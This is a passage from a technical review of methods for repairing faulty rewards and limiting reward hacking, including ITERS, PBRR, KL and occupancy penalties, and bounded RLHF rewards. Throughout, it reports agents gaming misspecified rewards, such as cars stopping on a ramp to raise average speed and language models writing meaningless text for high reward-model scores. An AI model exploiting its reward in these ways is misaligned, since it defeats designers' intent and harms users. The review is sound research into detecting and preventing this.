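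### Marking stretches of behaviour

Some behaviour is bad only when repeated. A single lane change on a motorway is normal, but three within a few seconds may be dangerous, and an expert looking at one action at a time can't distinguish the two cases. Carmel and Katz name longer sequences as future work, while Gajcin and colleagues designed their method, ITERS (iterative reward shaping), for such sequences.

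In each round of ITERS, the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the user then watches the ten episodes that score highest under the current reward. Misbehaviour that increases the reward should appear in these episodes. The user marks the start and end of any unwanted stretch, which can be at most five or seven steps long, depending on the task.

The user can also explain why they marked a stretch of behaviour by naming an important feature of the state, naming the actions that matter or writing a short rule. ITERS then makes 10,000 artificial stretches from each marked one, keeping the part the explanation identifies as important and replacing everything else with random values. If an engineer marked the delivery robot for weaving across a path and gave the steering as the reason, the new examples would contain the same steering in random places.

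A neural network, Rₛ, learns to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch. Its first examples come from an agent fully trained on the original reward, and all of these start with a count of zero. In later rounds, the agent trains on

original reward − λRₛ(most recent steps),

where λ is a penalty weight that the designer sets. Gajcin and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign but describe the added term as a penalty, so the prediction has to count against the agent.

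Because Rₛ predicts a count, the penalty grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, these counts can never fall, so a penalty that has grown too large stays too large.

The explanations save effort, but they also train the network to ignore everything else. For a driver who changes lanes too often, the important feature is the car's sideways position, and ITERS randomises the rest of the state, including the positions of other vehicles. The network therefore learns to penalise repeated lane changes even when they avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues criticised hand-written lane-change penalties for the same fault.

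### What ITERS achieved

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three environments, with three training runs for each value of λ. A program, not a person, marked stretches of behaviour that met a fixed criterion and supplied the explanation.

| | GridWorld | Highway driving | Inventory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the original reward | A cost for turning | A cost for changing lanes | A cost for deliveries |
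| Stretches that the program marked | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
| Values of λ tested | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Best value | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Average marks at the best value | 3 | 123 | 4 |

In GridWorld, an agent on a five-by-five grid can step forward or turn clockwise. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for turning. If the goal is more than two squares away, going there gives a negative return, while turning on the spot for the whole episode gives zero. The agent trained on this reward kept turning and never reached the goal.

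Unlike the behaviours that Carmel and Katz targeted, this misbehaviour was clearly rewarded, and ITERS removed it. With λ = 0.1, the agent performed about as well after 50 rounds as one trained on the correct reward. It did not reach that level with 0.01 or 0.05, and it improved more slowly with 0.2 than with 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues think a strong penalty applied to every action and discouraged good moves along with bad ones.

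The inventory agent buys stock over 14 days to meet a random daily demand that averages 30 items. The original reward increases with sales, subtracts the cost of the items bought and penalises shortages. Deliveries are free, so the agent can order every day without losing reward, and frequent orders help it respond to demand. With λ at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, ITERS performed as well as an agent trained with the delivery cost. At 0.01, it did better than the original agent but worse than the one trained with the delivery cost.

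The highway results are weaker. Only λ = 2 reduced lane changes to the level of an agent trained on the correct reward, while 0.5 and 1 did not reduce them within 50 rounds. Gajcin and colleagues plotted lane changes instead of the correct reward because agents trained on the original and correct rewards performed similarly overall. Their graph shows that the penalised behaviour became rarer, but not whether the car drove as safely or as fast as before. The similar performance also suggests that changing lanes earned the original agent little, so this was a milder test than GridWorld.

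ITERS needed far more marks here because the state is continuous and there are many ways for a car to change lanes too often. It generated 10,000 artificial stretches per mark, which turned the 123 marks into more than a million examples.

### How much work would a person have to do?

Gajcin and colleagues conclude that ITERS can correct a reward with only a handful of marked stretches, which is true of GridWorld and inventory management but not of highway driving. The number of marks also does not include the time a user spends watching episodes. A user who saw ten episodes in each of 50 rounds would watch 500, even if only three contained something to mark. The published counts cover only the best value of λ, which a real user would first have to find.

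The best values of the weight λ range from 0.1 to 2, and Gajcin and colleagues searched for them by hand. They could tell which value worked best because they had the correct reward to compare against. Anyone who had that reward would train on it directly. A real user would have to choose λ by watching the agent, which adds episodes to the total.

The simulated users could also state exactly what they disliked. In the inventory task, the explanation is the complete rule (more than five orders within seven days), so the designer could have used it as a penalty without training Rₛ. The highway and GridWorld criteria are just as easy to program. Gajcin and colleagues did not compare ITERS with a direct penalty or any other method, arguing that earlier work assumes human feedback agrees with the original reward. Like the traffic and Snake experiments, theirs do not include users who recognise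 bad behaviour but can't define it.

Penalising stretches of actions also makes learning harder. In GridWorld, the agent observes its position, its direction and the goal, but not its recent actions. After four turns it is back in the state where it started, so its input doesn't show whether another turn will complete a penalised stretch. It can only learn that turning in that state is bad on average, which also discourages the turns it needs to reach the goal. Adding the last few actions to the agent's input would solve this, but would make the learning problem larger.

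ITERS also requires tasks that divide into episodes, and its randomised examples may contain situations that could never occur. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and list a study with real users as future work.

### Later work

Carmel and Katz presented their method at a software engineering conference in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software* (2024). The summary again describes three case studies, with a very slight loss of performance in some and an improvement in others. Carmel and Katz had earlier proposed replacing the decision trees with scenarios that engineers can read and edit more easily. *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario Based Programming*, by Corsi, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, combines such scenarios with constrained training, in which the designer sets a limit instead of a penalty weight.

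*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) also uses explanations to recover from faulty rewards, but it seeks targeted explanations. Other researchers have automated reward revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, receives feedback on the resulting policy and revises the code. When the systems received matched feedback and the same amount of policy training, a combination of a few simple design choices performed significantly better than the earlier methods tested.

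## Can a faulty reward be repaired from comparisons between behaviours?

Comparing two whole episodes can be easier than marking a bad action or stretch of behaviour, because people have to find the bad part before they can mark it. The owner of the flowerbed could watch two deliveries and choose the better one without explaining what was wrong with the other. Researchers have used such choices to correct rewards that designers have already written. An earlier method needs only the written reward and the environment the designer wrote it for.

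### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the original reward as evidence about the intended objective. They assume that designers usually write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, and express this as

P(written reward | intended objective) ∝ exp(βG),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". G is the average return, measured by the intended objective, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A higher β stands for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended objective, given the reward that the designer wrote. An exact calculation would have to cover every reward the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

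Suppose the designers of the delivery robot tested it in a garden without flowers. An objective that ignores flowers and one that subtracts 10 for entering a flowerbed lead to the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether the robot should avoid flowers. If the two objectives were equally likely beforehand, they still are. The robot plans cautiously by sampling several plausible objectives and choosing the path whose lowest return across them is highest. In a new garden with a flowerbed, the short route returns −4 under the objective that penalises flowerbeds, while the detour returns 2 under both, so the robot takes the detour.

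Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The training map contained only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder versions, the agent saw each cell only as 50 numbers, with no label for lava. It still entered lava less often than an agent that maximised the written reward literally. Both agents did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that had to sort every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

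This caution makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, even good things such as a pot of gold. The method also fails when the original reward causes misbehaviour in training. Suppose the training garden has a flowerbed, and the designer can write a reward that sends the robot over the flowers or one that sends it round. With β = 1, a designer who doesn't care about flowers writes the "over" reward with a probability of 98%, since going over returns 6 and going round returns 2. For a designer who does care, going over returns −4 and going round still returns 2, so the probability is only 0.25%. If that designer writes the "over" reward by mistake, the calculation gives a probability of 99.7% that the flowers don't matter.

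More information from the designer can correct such a mistake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) developed a method for asking such questions. They trace faulty rewards partly to users' wrong beliefs about the agent, and use the possible causes of a faulty reward to choose questions about what the user intended.

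### Adding a correction to the original reward

Comparisons between episodes are another source of information. Most methods that learn from them assume that a person prefers episode A to episode B with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ),

where D is the return of A minus the return of B. The probability is 50% if the returns are equal, 88% if A's is higher by 2 and 99.8% if it is higher by 6. A neural network then learns a reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

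Learning a whole reward function this way takes many comparisons. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep the original reward and learn only a correction to add to it. They limit the correction to between −1 and 1 on each step and rescale the original reward to a similar size. They aim to train robots faster. The original reward can be a function written by a language model, a reward learned from demonstrations, or a rough hand-written guess, such as the negative distance between a robot's hand and an object.

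They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. A program made the comparisons by choosing the better of two short clips according to the true reward. Every kind of original reward led to better results than comparisons alone. In two tasks where an agent trained only on the original reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, adding the correction raised success to 100%. Having an original reward also helped when some of the choices were wrong. The success rates below are for pressing a button.

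| Original reward | 10% of choices wrong | 15% of choices wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Five volunteers also made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the agent with a hand-written reward again learned faster. The volunteers saw each clip's total reward on the screen, so they may not have judged the behaviour alone. Policies trained in simulation for 800,000 steps were also tested on a real robot arm. Those trained with the correction method picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95% of attempts, while those trained from comparisons alone never did. For pushing a block, the success rates were 95% with the correction method and 90% with comparisons alone.

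### Comparisons with a reference policy

A reward for moving a robot's hand towards an object is incomplete, but it guides the robot in roughly the right direction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead study rewards that lead to behaviour far from what the designers want. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations.

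In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, which in the first round is the original reward. Someone then compares episodes from the trained agent with episodes from the reference policy. A neural network learns from all the comparisons so far to predict a correction g for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). In the next round, the agent trains on the original reward plus g.

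The reference policy gives the comparisons a useful contrast, because two episodes from the same misbehaving agent may share the same fault. The network learns g by minimising the sum of three terms, where g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections over episode A:

1. the standard preference loss, which falls as the corrected reward makes the recorded choices more probable;
2. λ₁ times the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs for which the original reward already gives the preferred episode the higher return;
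3. λ₂ times the average of g(preferred episode)² over the other pairs.

The second term discourages changes on pairs that the original reward ordered correctly. When the original reward ordered a pair wrongly, the network could correct it by raising the return of the better episode or lowering that of the worse one. The third term penalises raising the better episode's return, so the network mostly lowers the worse one's. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. Both terms' weights equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the original reward ordered correctly, so they shrink as such pairs accumulate.

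### Correcting one overpaid route

In the garden example, the robot now has a third option, a ten-step route along the road, which the reference policy always takes. For simplicity, each route is a single transition with one reward. The owner's intended reward subtracts 10 for entering the flowerbed. The robot starts by driving over the flowers, and the owner prefers the reference policy's trip along the road. The original reward is 6 for the flowerbed route and 0 for the road, so it ranks this pair in the wrong order.

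Suppose training stops once the reward for the road is 2 higher than the reward for the flowerbed route, so the gap between them must change by 8. The standard loss alone raises the reward for the road and lowers the reward for the flowerbed route by the same amount. With the third term and λ₂ = 10, the reward for the road can rise by at most 0.05, so almost all of the change comes from lowering the reward for the flowerbed route.

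| Route | Intended reward | Original reward | After the standard loss | After the three-term loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the flowerbed | −4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Round the flowerbed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Along the road | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Route the robot takes | Round | Over | Road | Round |

The robot copies the reference policy with the standard loss, but with the three-term loss it finds the best route after one comparison, even though that comparison did not include the detour.

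The same design can leave the robot with a poor route if the original reward for a good one is too low. Suppose a path through a side gate should have a reward of 4 but originally has −1. After the first correction, the robot takes the detour, and the owner prefers it to the road. The original reward already orders this pair correctly, so the second term discourages further changes and the robot never tries the gate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example.

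Real routes also have many steps, and a comparison doesn't show which step's reward was too high. If the correction lowers the reward for leaving the depot, it affects the detour as well. Separating the flowerbed from the steps around it requires comparisons between more varied episodes.

### Four faulty rewards

Three of the four test environments come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. That paper defines nine faulty rewards of three kinds. Some give the wrong weight to the right goals, some measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time, and some measure the right quantity in too small an area. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. This could happen even when the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, so a designer can't rule out a fault by checking that the two usually rise together.

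Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the fourth environment, tomato watering, from Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. In each environment, a hidden reward represents the intended objective.

| Environment | Fault in the original reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |
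| Insulin dosing | Counts the cost of treatment instead of the health risk | Low costs at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Highway merging | Counts average speed instead of travel time | Automated cars block the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway stays fast | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human driving | 361 |
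| Tomato watering | Counts all tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters a few of the tomatoes | 361 |

In the pandemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. In the original study, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but would have been hard to defend politically. On the highway, small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

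The insulin agent sets a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* trained this agent to reduce health risk and judged it by cost. Larger networks made dangerously low blood sugar less likely but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two rewards, training the agent to reduce cost and judging it by health risk, so the behaviour that counted as reward hacking in one study was close to the goal of the other.

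### Results against other methods

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with two methods that learn a reward from scratch. They also compared it with Cao and colleagues' correction method, both with and without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and with training on the original reward with such a penalty. They scaled performance so that 0 is the reference policy's return under the hidden reward and 1 is the return of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward.

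After two rounds, PBRR performed substantially better than every other method in three of the four environments. By then it had used 722 comparisons for tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. In all four environments, it eventually outperformed the reference policy and matched or beat the other methods. Its performance was also steadier in every environment except insulin dosing. The other methods often improved and worsened from round to round, so a designer without access to the hidden reward wouldn't know when to stop.

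Highway merging was PBRR's weakest case. After two rounds, PBRR only matched a method that learned the reward from scratch, and there was no round in which it significantly outperformed every competitor. These results don't show that starting from the faulty reward saved any comparisons.

The tomato grid shows how the other methods went wrong. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch rewarded every entry into a tomato cell, although only the first visit waters the plant. Its agent stayed in one tomato cell instead of visiting the others. The agent using Cao and colleagues' method headed for the sprinkler and watered a few tomatoes on the way. Comparisons among its own episodes raised the rewards along that path, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

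Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues' method worked on robots because the original rewards in those tasks led towards the goal. This can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also tried a reward with its sign reversed, and although an agent could learn nothing useful from that reward alone, the correction still brought success to 100%. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, and one compared whole episodes while the other compared short clips.

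### Which parts of the method matter?

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the three-term loss with the standard one, returns fell and became less stable in all four environments. In the tomato grid, the agent tended only the few tomatoes that the reference policy tended. Removing either extra term alone made no difference in the tomato and merging environments. The second term mattered more in the pandemic environment, and the third mattered more in the insulin environment.

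The choice of comparisons mattered too. With the three-term loss added, Cao and colleagues' method was as efficient as PBRR only in the merging task. In another test, half of the comparisons were between two episodes from the trained agent. Early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, although the pandemic agent eventually did better than with ordinary PBRR.

PBRR worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests that the reference policy helps mainly by showing behaviour that the trained agent doesn't. But PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid when the original reward was a random function with no information about the task. It still worked with rewards that were too low for good behaviour. When the reward penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, for example, PBRR eventually came close to the best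 result but needed more comparisons.

### Training for longer on the repaired reward

A repaired reward may work only for the agent whose behaviour shaped the repair. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the final rewards for the pandemic, insulin and merging tasks, and performance was near-optimal in all three. They then continued training for more steps than the repair had used. Performance held steady or improved in the merging and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

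The insulin agent had probably found faults in the reward that never appeared in the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. But they had shortened training to save computing time, so someone who returned to the longer schedule used in earlier work could run into the problem. More rounds of comparisons might correct the new faults, as long as someone kept checking the agent.

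### Simulated choices and few runs

A program, rather than a person, made every comparison for PBRR, using the hidden reward and the probability formula above. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours to judge the 6,241 pairs in a single round for the pandemic. Those pairs come from only 158 episodes, 79 from each policy, so ranking the episodes instead might save much of that time, but this is untested.

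The program's errors were also convenient, since it was most reliable when the difference in return was large. In the tomato grid, slightly noisier choices did not reduce performance, but halving the program's sensitivity to differences in return did. With half the sensitivity, a pair that it would have ordered correctly 90% of the time is ordered correctly only 75% of the time. Real people might also make consistent mistakes, such as overlooking a health risk that develops slowly over a 20-day insulin episode.

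Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the correction network's settings using episodes from an agent trained on the hidden reward. A real designer would not have these episodes. They did the same for learning a reward from scratch, so this casts less doubt on the ranking of the methods than on how well PBRR would work in practice.

The main results average three runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more and compared the averages of the middle five of the nine. In every environment except merging, PBRR significantly outperformed each competing method in at least one round, and no method significantly outperformed PBRR after the first comparisons. But requiring only one significant round is a lenient test. In every environment except tomato watering, the extra runs also covered fewer rounds, so the results for later rounds still come from three runs.

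### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the returns of the policies used for comparisons, added up over all rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Running four times as many rounds therefore doubles the bound on total regret but halves the bound on average regret per round.

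The proof assumes that an episode's return is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires the algorithm to switch to a more informative pair of policies when the reference policy no longer provides enough information. Finding that pair is impractical with neural networks, so the version used in the four environments never switches, and the bound doesn't cover it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the switching version in three random environments with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds, but they used a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires.

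The version without switching has a separate guarantee. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its return under the hidden reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Because the policy has not changed, its episodes have already been compared with the reference policy's. The policy is also optimal under the repaired reward, so no reference episode can be better under that reward. If the repaired reward matches every comparison, no reference episode was better under the hidden reward either.

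This argument requires error-free choices based on how far each action falls short of the best one, comparisons that cover every episode either policy could produce, and a repaired reward that fits them all. It also requires the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to fade to zero and training to find the optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the guarantee covers their experiments, but the program that compared episodes in those experiments made random errors and judged them by total reward. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will stop changing or come close to the best one. With a randomly initialised reference policy, which worked well in the experiments, it guarantees only that the trained agent will do no worse than that policy.

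## Can exploitation be limited without finding the reward's faults?

Repairing a reward from comparisons requires someone to notice each kind of misbehaviour. Other methods limit how much an agent can gain from faults nobody has found yet. Designers can penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, or compress the reward so that extreme scores earn little extra.

### When is an imperfect reward safe to maximise?

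In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward function that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always or never cleans a given room. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more to the owner.

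Even the reward for two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the bedroom, on 60% of days, and another cleans the bedroom on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy earns more reward (0.6 against 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions. They proved that if the agent may choose any stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that come close to the maximum reward doesn't help. They conclude that designers must restrict the policies, limit the optimisation or stop relying on maximising a reward.

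The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue an excellent policy that the agent would never find.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define reward hacking less strictly. The original reward must correlate with the intended one over the states and actions that the reference policy encounters, but it may be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a reward does worse than the reference policy under the intended reward. This definition excludes merely mediocre results and rewards that never resembled the intended one.

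In the garden example, the owner intended a reward of −4 for driving over the flowerbed and 0 for taking the road, as the reference policy does. A robot that learns to drive over the flowers is therefore hacking its reward. If the reference policy also drove over them, the same behaviour wouldn't count as hacking, so how much the definition rules out depends on how good the reference policy is.

### The KL penalty as a change to the reward

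Penalties for departing from a reference policy are standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers train a *reward model* on people's comparisons between responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reference policy is usually the language model as it was before this second stage.

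The usual penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and developers can apply the penalty to each token. The reward for a token is then

−β ln(p/pᵣₑ𝒻),

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the token, pᵣₑ𝒻 is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last token also receives the score of the whole response.

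If β = 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty for writing that token is 0.1 × ln 8 ≈ 0.21. If the token's probability has halved, there is a bonus of about 0.07. On average the penalties are at least as large as the bonuses, and they cancel out only if the original and trained models give the same probabilities.

The delivery robot shows what this penalty does to rewarded misbehaviour. Suppose its reference policy drives over the flowerbed on 10% of deliveries and takes the detour on the rest, and treat each route as a single action. The best policy under the penalty chooses each route with a probability proportional to

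(probability under the reference policy) × exp(original return/β).

With returns of 6 and 2, this gives the following shares:

| β | Deliveries over the flowerbed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 10 | 14% |

No value of β brings the share down to the reference policy's 10%, because the original reward still favours the flowerbed. The penalty limits how much more often the robot misbehaves than it did before training.

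Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the latest trained model. In theory, k rounds of training with strength β lead to the same policy as one round with β/k, so two rounds with β = 4 would send the robot over the flowers on 45% of deliveries. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this on language models. The reward model's scores were roughly as expected, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the higher true reward to the course of training, which the theory leaves out.

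### Comparing the states an agent reaches

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions, and small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot's chance of falling into a ditch it can't leave is 0.1% per step under the reference policy and 1% under the trained one. The two policies look almost the same at any single step, but over 200 steps the chance of ending up in the ditch is 18% under the reference policy and 87% under the trained one.

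Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in the insulin simulator. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy in each situation, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the share of time that each policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. This is equivalent to comparing the policies' actions for a chatbot trained on single responses, but the two comparisons can differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

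They also replace KL divergence with *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. To calculate it, one divides the trained policy's share of time in a state by the reference policy's share, averages this ratio over the trained policy's steps and subtracts 1. For example, a trained policy might spend half its time in one state. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time there, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the square root of χ² is about 4.9. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, KL rises to about 3.9 and the square root of χ² to about 50. The χ² penalty is therefore much stronger against behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

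To apply the penalty, a neural network called a *discriminator* learns to tell the two policies' steps apart, which yields an estimate of the ratio. The reward for each step becomes

original reward − (λ/√χ²) × estimated ratio,

where λ is the penalty weight.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the benefit. If the original and intended rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

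improvement in intended return ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in original return − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

Improvements in the original and intended returns are measured relative to the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. If r = 0.8 and the original return improves by 2, the intended return improves by at least 0.625 when √χ² is 2.5. When √χ² is 5, the bound falls to −1.25, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound also holds only if the trained policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Designers can rarely measure r because the intended reward is unknown.

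### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on highway merging, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and tomato watering, the environments later used to test reward repair. They also trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger reward model representing the intended reward. The table gives median intended returns over five runs, using the best variant of each kind of penalty.

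| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
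| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not tested |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalties on actions prevented this collapse but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties in all four environments where the two differ, though only slightly on the highway. The choice of occupancy penalty also matters, since a χ² penalty based on states alone reached only −2.18 on the highway.

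The language model scored 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, and its results varied less between runs with the χ² penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger reward model because they found that a language model could exploit it too, so the "intended" reward in this test was only a better proxy.

They also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the intended return, which a designer normally can't do, so the results show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve but don't provide a practical way to choose one.

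### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, used the same five environments and found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited some states that the reference policy never reaches. The penalty in those states should be enormous, but the discriminator had received too few training updates to estimate the ratio well. Giving the discriminator more updates greatly reduced these visits.

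Their own method considers every possible intended reward that has correlation r with the original one, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This also gives a tighter bound, raising the guaranteed improvement in the example above from 0.625 to 0.7.

The resulting policies had the best worst-case returns, as expected from a method that trains for them, and remained competitive under the intended reward. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 plausible rewards at each of several correlations for the highway and pandemic tasks. Their method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that it copes with unknown faults.

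The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues trained policies at several values of r and kept the policy with the best worst-case return, which meant an r of 0.3 for the highway and 0.9 for insulin. In their formula, the penalty is more than six times as strong at 0.3 as at 0.9. They write that there is no principled way to choose the best value.

### Putting a bound on the reward

A reward model learns from ordinary responses and can give very high scores to unusual ones that people would dislike. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that a learned reward may have pathologically high values along at least one dimension. A designer can weaken the incentive to seek such scores without knowing which responses receive them.

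In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR takes the reward model's score for the language model's response, subtracts the score for a reference model's response to the same prompt, and puts the difference into the preference formula described earlier for learning from comparisons. The formula is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the language model's response to the reference response.

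| Score above the reference | Reward | Gain from 2 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses to a prompt but weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores, because other parts of the reward can now outweigh the gain from a higher score. For example, if filling a response with impressive phrases raises its score from 4 to 6 above the reference and adds 0.1 to the KL penalty, the model gains 1.9 overall without the sigmoid but loses about 0.08 with it.

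The bound also stops a few huge scores from making up for many poor responses. A model that scores 20 above the reference on one prompt in ten and 1 below it on the others scores 1.1 above the reference on average. After the sigmoid, its average reward is 0.34, less than the 0.5 it would get by matching the reference every time.

Fu and colleagues give another reason for the bound. Their main training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict returns, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. They prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use a γ of 0.999, which makes the limit a million. That is too high to show that the bound makes training more stable, so the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

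### How bounded rewards performed

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and about 33,000 training examples from UltraFeedback, a set of compared responses. The reward model matched the recorded preferences on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with the win rate adjusted for response length.

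| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the unchanged score made the model's answers useless. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of technical and poetic phrases. In another experiment, a model asked to compare the prices of holidays in the Caribbean and Las Vegas described the beaches at length and gave no prices.

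Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed. One likely reason is that its limits follow the running average, so they rise as the model learns to exploit the reward model. PAR instead measures scores against a fixed reference.

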